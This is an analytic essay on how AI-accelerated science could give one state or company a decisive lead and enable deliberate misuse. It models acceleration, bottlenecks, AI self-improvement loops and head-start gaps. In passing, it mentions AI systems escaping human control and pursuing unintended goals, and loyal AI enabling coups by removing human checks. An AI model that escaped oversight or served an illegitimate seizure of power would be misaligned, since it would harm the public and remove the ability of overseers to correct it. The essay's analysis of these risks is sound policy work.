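# Misuse risk from advanced AI: how faster science could concentrate power and enable harmful uses by states

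## The argument in outline and where it came from

Misuse risk from advanced artificial intelligence is the risk that people deliberately use AI, or technology developed with it, to do serious harm. This covers both a fraudster with a chatbot and a government with a new weapon. The most serious worry is about states, and any company or small group that might gain similar powers. The argument for taking that worry seriously has four claims, each of which depends on those before it.

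1. Acceleration: advanced AI makes science and technology progress much faster than human researchers could manage alone.
2. Lead: the faster research puts one developer or one state ahead of its rivals.
3. Power: whoever is ahead turns the better technology into power over others, abroad or at home.
4. Harmful use: the people who hold that power use it to do harm on purpose.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives an example that covers most steps in the chain. In the example, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing by a factor of ten. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter an attack because an enemy cannot easily find them. A state that learned to find them years before anyone else could threaten its rivals, and its leaders would decide whether and how to use that advantage.

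In this argument, nobody has to behave badly before the last step. Faster science might produce both a cure for a disease and a way to track submarines, possibly from the same advance in materials. That makes the early steps hard to object to or stop.

### Four terms

Transformative AI is AI that brings a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a longer version that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems might be able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a change. They might be able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in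 2016 or earned more than half its wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the change. The acceleration claim requires only the first of these, which is less demanding than matching every human ability. A system that reads the literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments could qualify even if it were useless at much else. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* distinguishes a weaker sense, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, from the stronger one. The argument about states requires something near the stronger sense.

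Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute to build as the largest of 2010. Since the autumn of 2024, developers have also obtained better answers by letting a model use more compute on a problem after training. A large stock of chips is therefore useful both for building a model and for running it on research. Pruet and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and the lead claim depends largely on the answer.

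An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are public, so anyone can download and run it. If the best models were all open-weight, a lead would have to come from something else, such as compute or the skill to use it. Daniel Dewey (2017) discussed whether models should be open in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as the Open Philanthropy officer in charge of the subject. He said that people who fear a small group will take an outsized share of influence have reason to favour openness, while those who fear that attack is easier than defence, so that a single hostile actor could cause immense harm, have reason to keep models closed. He called this a shallow analysis and doubted that any simple conceptual answer existed.

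Power becomes concentrated when a few people gain control over decisions that previously needed the consent or work of many. Power is already unequal, but it is still somewhat spread out. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1 per cent. Power stays spread out partly because large undertakings need large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Hadshar argues that a group with enough capable AI could attempt things on that scale without persuading as many people that the work was acceptable. She does not think extreme concentration is inevitable, because AI progress might stall early enough for those behind to catch up, or existing institutions might spread the gains.

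### Origins, 2015 to 2017

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the charity evaluator GiveWell published in August 2015, has a short section headed "Peace, security, and privacy" on what governments and other organisations might do with AI that works as intended. Open Philanthropy's staff were looking into the field as a possible area for grants, and they gave most of their attention to the best-known argument about danger from AI at the time. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described a machine far more capable than people that pursues a badly chosen goal and escapes their control.

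The section gives three examples. Governments could use machine learning to sift the data they collect through surveillance. Cyberattacks could become a military or terrorist danger, especially as more everyday devices go online. And systems with superhuman ability in fields such as strategic planning or research could become powerful tools for a state, even managing its military operations and strategy. If one nation expected another to gain such systems, that expectation alone might destabilize relations between them, including nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, was then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu and was advising Open Philanthropy. He suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and among the hardest to address.

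This is thin evidence because it is one adviser's judgement from a conversation, and Open Philanthropy presented it as that. In the same section, Open Philanthropy remarked that the organisations most active in the field had not made such scenarios a major focus, although the risks seemed potentially as important as loss of control. That remark also rests on conversation with Amodei, who reviewed the section before publication, so it is not independent support. Open Philanthropy listed the relative size of the two dangers as a question for further work.

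The 2015 text barely mentions acceleration and only lists research among the things AI might become good at. Karnofsky made acceleration central the next year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post that shares its main title with the 2015 text. He argued that AI could be transformative because it enables or speeds up the development of "enormously powerful technologies", and he defined misuse risk as the risk of those technologies falling into the wrong hands, such as those of authoritarians, terrorists or other power-seeking people or institutions. He wrote that the potential damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent if AI sped up a powerful enough technology by enough.

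Under this definition, the dangerous technology could be something AI helped somebody invent, such as a pathogen or a missile defence, rather than an AI system itself. The phrase "in the wrong hands" implies both that the wrong people would get the technology before everyone else and that this lead would give them power, but Karnofsky's post doesn't explain how either would happen.

Dewey made part of this argument in 2017. He pictured a future in which most of humanity's influence on the world flows through AI systems, much as the Industrial Revolution shifted most of its energy use to new sources. A shift that large gives countries and companies a chance to gain influence at one another's expense, and he expected that some would race for it or even start a conflict to forestall a rival. He classed as misuse the risk that a government or company might gain a really strong advantage and use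 it in ways that did not serve most people, possibly changing the distribution of resources and rights.

His usage is wider than Karnofsky's. It would include a company that used its advantage to write the rules in its own favour, even if the company had built no weapon and meant no harm. The term more often has the narrower meaning of serious harm done deliberately. The two meanings can be hard to separate, because people who strip others of their rights for gain know they are causing harm even if that is not their aim.

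Karnofsky did not think misuse scenarios should dominate thinking about the consequences of AI, any more than they should for any other powerful technology. He expected those consequences to be good on the whole, including better medical diagnosis and faster work on sustainable energy. He also worried that people whom a foundation paid to think about misuse would have reason to draw as much attention to it as they could, which might bring on regulation before anyone knew what to regulate. He asked only whether anything done early could lay the groundwork for avoiding misuse later. His comparison with other technologies is fair as a warning against fixating on misuse. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because by his own definition AI would speed up those other technologies, and whatever dangers they carry would arrive sooner and closer together.

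The argument has since moved from philanthropy into the study of international security. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, none of whom claimed to be able to predict what would happen, and they named the early Cold War as perhaps the closest historical parallel. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that a state with a decisive advantage from AI far more capable than people could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy. They also report objections from doubters, who point out that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that spies might make any lead short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle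 to overcome.

### Why an obedient system is enough

In all four claims, the AI system can do exactly what its operator wants. For example, a defence ministry might ask for a sensor that finds submarines and get one that works, and the danger would come from what the ministry plans to do with it. Dewey spent much of his talk on a different problem, misalignment, in which AI systems fail to reliably pursue what their operators intend.

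Obedience in AI systems can even add to the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, observe that dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check, and a ruler could rely on them more safely the more dependable they were.

Making AI do as it is told would therefore not solve the problem of misuse, and in one respect might make it worse. Hadshar counts distrust of AI among the reasons why power might stay distributed, because people who want to seize power may hold back if they fear that the system will turn on them. Making AI obedient would remove that fear. Some safety work, though, helps with both misuse and disobedient AI. For example, auditing an AI system for hidden aims makes it harder for either a person or another AI to tamper with it. Karnofsky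 also suggested in 2016 that good progress on accidents would free people to think about misuse.

### What doubt about one claim does to the whole

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives each claim an even chance of being true, on the condition that all the claims before it are true. The chance that the whole chain holds is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 per cent. These are invented numbers, and their use is to show how the total behaves. At 80 per cent for each claim it comes to 41 per cent. Leave three claims at 80 and cut the remaining one to 10, and it drops to about 5 per cent, whichever claim takes the cut. For the chain as a whole to be as likely as not, each claim would need about 84 per cent.

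The condition in that calculation matters because a six-month head start means much more if AI speeds up research tenfold than if it speeds it up by 10%. Someone who doubts that any state will gain a commanding lead might still expect one if the acceleration is large. Multiplying four estimates, each made without regard to the others, would probably make the argument look weaker than it is.

The probability given to the acceleration claim must also include the chance that AI of this kind arrives in the relevant period. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, which Open Philanthropy itself later described as a very contentious view. If acceleration is given 10 per cent and each of the other claims 50 per cent, the probability that they all hold is a little over 1 per cent. Ten years on, a higher figure is easier to defend. Rendall and colleagues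 cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that estimated arrival dates have quickly moved earlier since.

A low product does not refute the argument. Karnofsky made his case in terms of expected value, where a small chance of a very large and lasting harm can outweigh a more likely but smaller one. The product is also the probability of only this one chain of events, and harm could come about in fewer steps. A government could use AI on its own surveillance data without any speed-up in science, and a state that expected its rival to pull ahead might attack before any lead existed.

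## How AI could speed up science and technology

To develop a new technology, researchers come up with an idea, design an experiment to test it, run the experiment and analyse the results. If the idea holds up, engineers turn it into something that works outside the laboratory, and factories make it in quantity. AI is much better at some of these steps than others, so how much it can speed up the whole process depends on how long the other steps take.

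### From idea to production

AI could help develop a radar-absorbing coating that makes aircraft harder to detect. Pruet and colleagues list such a coating among the possible advances with consequences for deterrence. An AI system can search the literature on absorbing materials, propose a few thousand candidates, calculate how each would behave and rank them. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a review of AI in research, describes three kinds of system that do such work. Specialised programs like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, perform one difficult calculation. Assistants like ChatGPT's Deep Research respond to a scientist's requests. Agents like Google's Co-Scientist take a goal, split it into tasks and work through them, often as a team of programs that criticise one another's proposals. With an agent, the scientist may do little more than set the objective and supervise.

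Then somebody has to make the coating and test whether it survives rain and heat on a real wing. Jedlička also describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI directs robots that handle the equipment. These laboratories can run through the night and test many samples at once, but testing how a panel weathers over a year still takes a year. In a drug trial, researchers likewise have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

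Production can be even slower. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) reports that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Approvals also take time and sometimes never come, even for the data centres that AI runs on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

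Simulations could reduce the time researchers spend waiting for physical experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect good simulations to replace some experiments in materials science, robotics and parts of biology. This works best where scientists understand the underlying physics well enough to calculate the answer, which they may not for a new kind of material.

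### An equation for new ideas

Economists who study long-run growth describe discovery with a short equation that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. In a form that Cunningham and colleagues give, it is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the existing stock of knowledge, or the level of technology.
- Ȧ, read "A dot", is the rate of discovery: how much new knowledge adds to A in a given time.
- L is research effort, which used to mean the number of researchers.
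- λ (lambda) measures how far extra researchers raise the rate of discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers discover twice as much. If it is below 1 they get in one another's way, for instance by solving the same problem twice.
- β (beta) measures how much harder discovery becomes as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0, a steady effort keeps technology improving by the same percentage every year. If it is above 0, researchers find the easy things first, and improvement slows unless effort keeps rising.

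In fields from agriculture to semiconductors β has been well above 0, which means that steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, which are in the range economists estimate for the whole economy. If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. After that, it has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because the easy discoveries run out ten times as fast. Over a decade, that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly calculate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into a decade.

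The acceleration factor is how many times faster research advances with AI than without it. In this case it is ten, so ten years of research with AI would produce as much progress as 100 years without it.

No country could train 600 times as many scientists in ten years, but a company with enough chips could run 600 times as many copies of a program. It is much less clear whether those copies would count towards L as scientists do, because scientists can also do physical work in laboratories.

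### What the slow steps do to the total

Let a be the share of research time that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The acceleration factor S is then

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Here 1 − a is the time that stays as it was, and a/k is what remains of the time that AI has shortened. (Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program runs on extra processors.)

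In a hypothetical ten-year project, researchers spend eight years reading, calculating and writing software, and two years making and testing things. AI speeds up the first kind of work, which is a = 0.8 of the total, by a factor of k = 100. The eight years shrink to about a month, but making and testing still takes two years, so the project takes 2.08 years and is 4.8 times faster. If making and testing took only six months of the original ten years, a would be 0.95, and the project would take about seven months, 17 times faster.

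| Share of research time that AI speeds up (a) | S if k = 10 | S if k = 100 | S if k is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Beyond a certain point, further improvements in AI hardly speed up a project. In the project with two years of testing, AI that worked 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would raise S only from 4.8 to 5.0, whereas halving the testing time would nearly double it, to 9.3. A tenfold acceleration, like the one Pruet and colleagues imagine for undersea sensing, requires AI to speed up at least 90 per cent of the work, no matter how fast the AI is.

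The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow ones take as long as before. The first assumption fails if a laboratory runs experiments in parallel, and the second fails if a state in a hurry waives approvals or starts building before the tests are finished. AI can also make a slow step take longer. If it sends a thousand promising candidates to a laboratory that can test fifty a year, waiting for tests may become the longest part of the project.

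### The case for a large acceleration, and a doubt about its direction

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing capacity for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of AI researchers that a given share of chips could support might grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so they describe the growth in AI effort as more than 500 times faster. That figure compares annual percentage growth, about 2,400 per cent for AI and 4 per cent for humans. Measured by how often each doubles, AI effort would still grow about 80 times faster.

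This growth matters once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, which they think is likely within two decades. Their conservative scenario for the following ten years assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and that AI doesn't speed up its own development through a feedback loop. Research effort from AI still grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade. They estimate that a century of progress in that time would require about a 1,000-fold increase, and they allow another factor of ten because experiments and equipment slow research down. The projected growth is well above that total, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

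The allowance for experiments and equipment is the weak point, because any fixed allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for missing laboratories. If the bottleneck formula holds and a is 0.8, extra thinking can speed up research by at most a factor of five, so ten million AI researchers would produce about the same speedup as ten thousand.

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of thinking into planning the most useful experiments and analysing the results, and that investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and for robots to staff them. In the formula, this means *a* rises over the decade. This is plausible for many fields, though the laboratories would have to be built first.

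They also argue that the slowest fields do not hold back overall progress, because it is an average across fields. Medicine and high-energy physics could stand still, and the world might still get a century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. That may be true of technology in general, but it is weaker support for the argument about states, because a state that wants a particular weapon needs progress in the fields that weapon depends on. If the weapon needs a new alloy, advances in number theory will not provide it.

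The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Pruet and colleagues, argue that AI might slow science down by making better predictions from incorrect theories. Researchers who get good predictions have less reason to look for a better theory, and in the extreme case a whole field gets stuck. Something like this happened long before AI, when astronomers put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They could predict the positions of the planets fairly well by adding smaller circles to the planets' circular orbits, and they kept that model for well over a thousand years.

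Pruet and colleagues compare this with the Microsoft chief executive's stated goal of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Neither is a measurement. People who doubt that AI will do much for science can point to evidence that research has become less efficient as the number of papers has grown, while those who expect a speed-up can point to AI's success in predicting the outcomes of experiments, which is also what worries Kapoor and Narayanan. Pruet and colleagues think the case for substantial acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of AI's effect and no sound way to project it.

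In terms of Jones's equation, the worry is that predictions accumulate without adding much to A. This is a more serious problem for science than for weapons. An engineer choosing a material for the nose of a missile wants to know whether it will melt, and an accurate prediction is enough even if the theory behind it is poor. The objection applies more strongly to the hope, or fear, that AI will make discoveries nobody is looking for. Pruet and colleagues give the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the quantum algorithms for breaking encryption as examples of surprising disruptions, and they consider it an open question whether AI can make such discoveries.

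### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so *a* is close to 1, and AI's results are easiest to see in this field. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warns that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. This review is itself a bottleneck, because a model can write proofs much faster than experts can read them.

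By August, OpenAI had a way to avoid some of this checking. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that each solve, or make substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. The results came from an early version of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. Quartz (2026) reported that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that all ten proofs were complete in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians cared about, but that is far less work than checking a 249-page manuscript.

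The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account that the model found the arguments and humans then prepared the manuscripts with its help. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 of computing, according to the same account. This appears to be the total, although the software developer Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each problem, and it is very cheap either way.

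Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The company chose which results to publish, so they show that the model can solve such problems but not how often it does. No one can calculate an acceleration factor from them either, because that would require knowing how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says that Anthropic and Google have reported advances of their own, and suggests that better mathematics could speed up medicine and engineering. It may, but a new theorem would still have to go through all the slow steps before it led to a treatment.

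Generous and colleagues illustrate how much depends on cheap checking. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, who together produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects many codes. Each idea therefore costs over a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At well under a dollar each, these ideas are worth trying even if each is a million times less likely to work than one of the mathematicians' ideas. They call this "scientific strip-mining".

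Their figures are illustrative, and the comparison only works for problems where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. If each idea needed a physical sample that cost $10,000 to make and test, the same thousand ideas would cost $10 million. Code-breaking is one military field that meets this condition, at least in part. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used its Claude model to find cryptographic weaknesses a few days before OpenAI's announcement, after spending $100,000 on computing.

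### AI research on AI itself

AI research is also largely software work, and its results can improve the AI doing it. If AI finds better algorithms, they make it more capable, which helps it find more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that such a loop would keep accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues let A in Jones's equation stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In their calculation, the loop sustains itself without growth in staff or chips if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

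1. The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
2. The response of research effort to AI ability is the proportion by which effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. They have almost no direct evidence on this.
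3. The response of ability to efficiency is about 6.5, meaning that AI gains 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Equivalently, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency must produce at least a 2.7-fold gain in research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic to see whether it does. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

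The fourfold figure is a self-assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point. Self-reports deserve some suspicion, because when METR measured the effect of early-2025 tools on experienced programmers, the programmers became less productive.

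The other inputs are also uncertain, and they can change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which covers more of the process of building a model. If they used that figure and kept the other inputs the same, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent from Anthropic's staff would be enough. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will become self-sustaining in the near future. That conclusion is reasonable given such rough numbers, but I would not rely on it.

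Other signs point to a growing role for AI in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the company's Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than human researchers in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Because this figure measures the computing put into AI coding, it is better evidence of what OpenAI expects from the technology than of what it has achieved so far.

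AI research has its own slow steps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. Having more ideas to test therefore means a longer wait for chips. Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes and AI improves only the second. The total computing needed is the sum of what each process needs, which gives the bottleneck formula in other symbols, 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. However large A₂ becomes, A can never exceed A₁.

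A large acceleration doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario doesn't include one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. The pace of new model releases is therefore a poor indicator of whether the loop has started.

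Forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that a central measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with a strong record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because AI might take over the work of every researcher at a company and still have too few chips to speed up progress that much.

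### The physical sciences

If AI does speed up its own development, the gains may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up first in tasks that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. They can imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry leading to new materials while progress in messier fields remains slow.

Military technology depends mostly on the physical sciences. Pruet and colleagues give four examples of advances that could upset deterrence: radar-absorbing coatings, undersea sensors, batteries that store more energy, and code-breaking. All but the last are advances in the physical sciences.

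The best evidence that AI is speeding up these sciences comes from specialised programs. Generous and colleagues ask how long three advances would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

- Between 1994 and 2016 the accuracy of predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s.
- FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. Faster chips alone would not have provided that speed until 2045.
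- An AI search found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so the same number would have taken them 160 years.

These gains are large, but they are three selected successes, all in prediction or calculation. A compound that a program predicts to be stable still has to be made, and nobody knows how many of the 400,000 would be useful in armour or a missile. The 45,000-fold speedup is a value of k in the bottleneck formula. If simulation took up half the time of a weapons project, speeding it up by that much would make the project at most twice as fast.

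General-purpose AI might also help by bringing together ideas from separate fields. Generous and colleagues cite work by Sourati and Evans on important innovations in materials, which found that discovery slowed by more than 50 per cent on average, and in some cases by more than a decade, when the researchers who knew the necessary concepts were several acquaintances apart. An AI system that has read all the relevant papers can connect those concepts without the researchers having to meet. This shortens the search for an idea, which in some fields takes much longer than the experiment that follows.

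As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no breakthrough from AI that could undermine American military superiority. This does little to reassure them, because a state that had made one would try to keep it secret. They also expect problems even if AI speeds up research by much less than a century of progress in a decade. If changing a warhead takes ten years and research moves three times as fast as before, science will have advanced by 30 years of normal progress by the time the warhead enters service.

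## How faster research becomes a lead over rivals

A country gains an advantage by speeding up its research before its rivals do, or by going faster than they do once both have started. If every country's research sped up tenfold on the same day, no country would gain on another.

### What a head start is worth

Take two states with equally good science. Without AI, each makes one year of normal progress per year. The first state starts to use AI that speeds up its research by a factor of g, and the second starts to use equally good AI L years later. Once both have started, and t years after the first one did, their total progress is

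- first state: g × t
- second state: L + g × (t − L)

The second state spent L years at the normal pace, which is why L appears on its own. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

gap = (g − 1) × L

The gap grows until the second state starts. After that, it no longer depends on the time t, so it stays the same size, measured in years of normal progress.

If g is 10, a lead of four months becomes a gap of 9 × 1/3 = 3 years, and a lead of two years becomes a gap of 18. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be just as decisive. If g is 10, those leads produce gaps of 9 to 27 years, so only the top of his range matches the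 Gulf War gap. A gap of 20 to 30 years needs a lead of about 2.2 to 3.3 years. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, which implies a g somewhat above 10.

| Lead (L) | Gap if g = 2 | Gap if g = 5 | Gap if g = 10 | Gap if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.3 years | 1.3 years | 3 years | 6.3 years |
| 7 months | 0.6 years | 2.3 years | 5.3 years | 11 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 8 years | 18 years | 38 years |
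| 3 years | 3 years | 12 years | 27 years | 57 years |

A state that is 18 years of normal progress behind can cover those 18 years in 1.8 once it also does research at ten times the normal speed. In calendar time, it is never further behind than the leader's head start, L. Faster research doesn't lengthen this delay, but it increases how much technology the leader can develop during it. The leader has to build something with that technology before the delay ends.

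### Changing the assumptions

The acceleration might keep rising. Suppose it starts at tenfold and doubles every year, for each state from its own starting date, and the second state starts four months late. The gap grows from 3.4 years of normal progress when the second state starts to 23.5 years of normal progress by the end of the first state's third year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only grow, and at an increasing rate. The arithmetic partly supports this, since a small lead becomes a large gap with no further effort by the leader. But the second state is still only about four months behind on the calendar. To lengthen that delay, the leader has to use its lead in some other way, such as buying up the supply of chips or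 sabotaging its rival. And if the leader's research reaches a limit, the follower reaches the same limit a few months later and the gap closes.

A state that never gets the AI falls another nine years of normal progress behind every year. Pruet and colleagues think this could happen to most countries if the important thresholds need far more computing than anyone has paid for so far. Only the United States and perhaps China could then reach them, and the rest would risk military irrelevance unless they made an international agreement. Europe is only slightly better placed than most. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts its AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the best and its share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent.

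A follower gains more from stealing the AI early than from stealing a large share of its discoveries. Suppose a follower is 18 years behind and steals half of the results that separate it from the leader, which cuts the gap to 9 years. If it then learns half of the remaining difference every year, the gap falls below one year in a little over three years. Suppose instead that the follower copies the AI itself four months after the leader began to use it, and has enough chips to run it. The leader then has sole use of the AI for four months instead of two years, and the gap never exceeds three years.

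A follower with less compute may never reach the leader's speed. If its own acceleration factor is only h, the gap keeps widening by g − h years of normal progress every year. The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of h for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Assume that AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work by a factor of k, and that k rises in proportion to compute. If the leader has k = 100 and the follower k = 10, they speed up their research 9.2-fold and 5.3-fold, and the gap widens by nearly four years every year. If they have k = 1,000 and k = 100, the factors are 9.9 and 9.2, and most of the leader's advantage disappears because both states spend most of their time waiting for laboratory work. Extra compute therefore helps most while thinking is still the slow part of research.

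The follower could also speed up its research more than the leader if it had more laboratories, more robots or less caution. If the follower sped up 12-fold and the leader 10-fold, the follower would close a three-year gap in eighteen months. Aschenbrenner worries that China could outpace the leader if it stole an American system and took fewer precautions with it.

### How leads shrink and how they last

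Developers with little compute have so far stayed fairly close to those with a lot. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, they can do this by improving algorithms and data faster than their better-resourced rivals, copying those rivals' innovations, or using the rivals' models. One way to use a rival's model is to train on text it generates, which developers call distillation. This doesn't require a break-in, because anyone who can put questions to a model can collect its answers, although the company's terms may forbid it.

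Distillation may account for a large share of the catching up. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. The estimate is rough and reported second-hand, and published research or theft could also explain part of the difference. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in their export controls, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Both measures would benefit Anthropic by holding back its competitors.

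Nobody has published a good measure of how much AI developers lose to spies. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. He thought their secret algorithms might be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power. If he was right about both, a rival could end a lead in algorithms whenever it chose to steal them. Soviet spies similarly shortened their country's path to the atomic bomb.

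Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, but they are not typical. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research showing that of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments.

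Open-weight release gives a model to anyone with the chips to run it. Most of the leading Chinese developers release their best models this way, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. This helps the leaders as well as other followers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is known for getting more out of fewer chips, and an American company can study its methods and apply them to many more chips.

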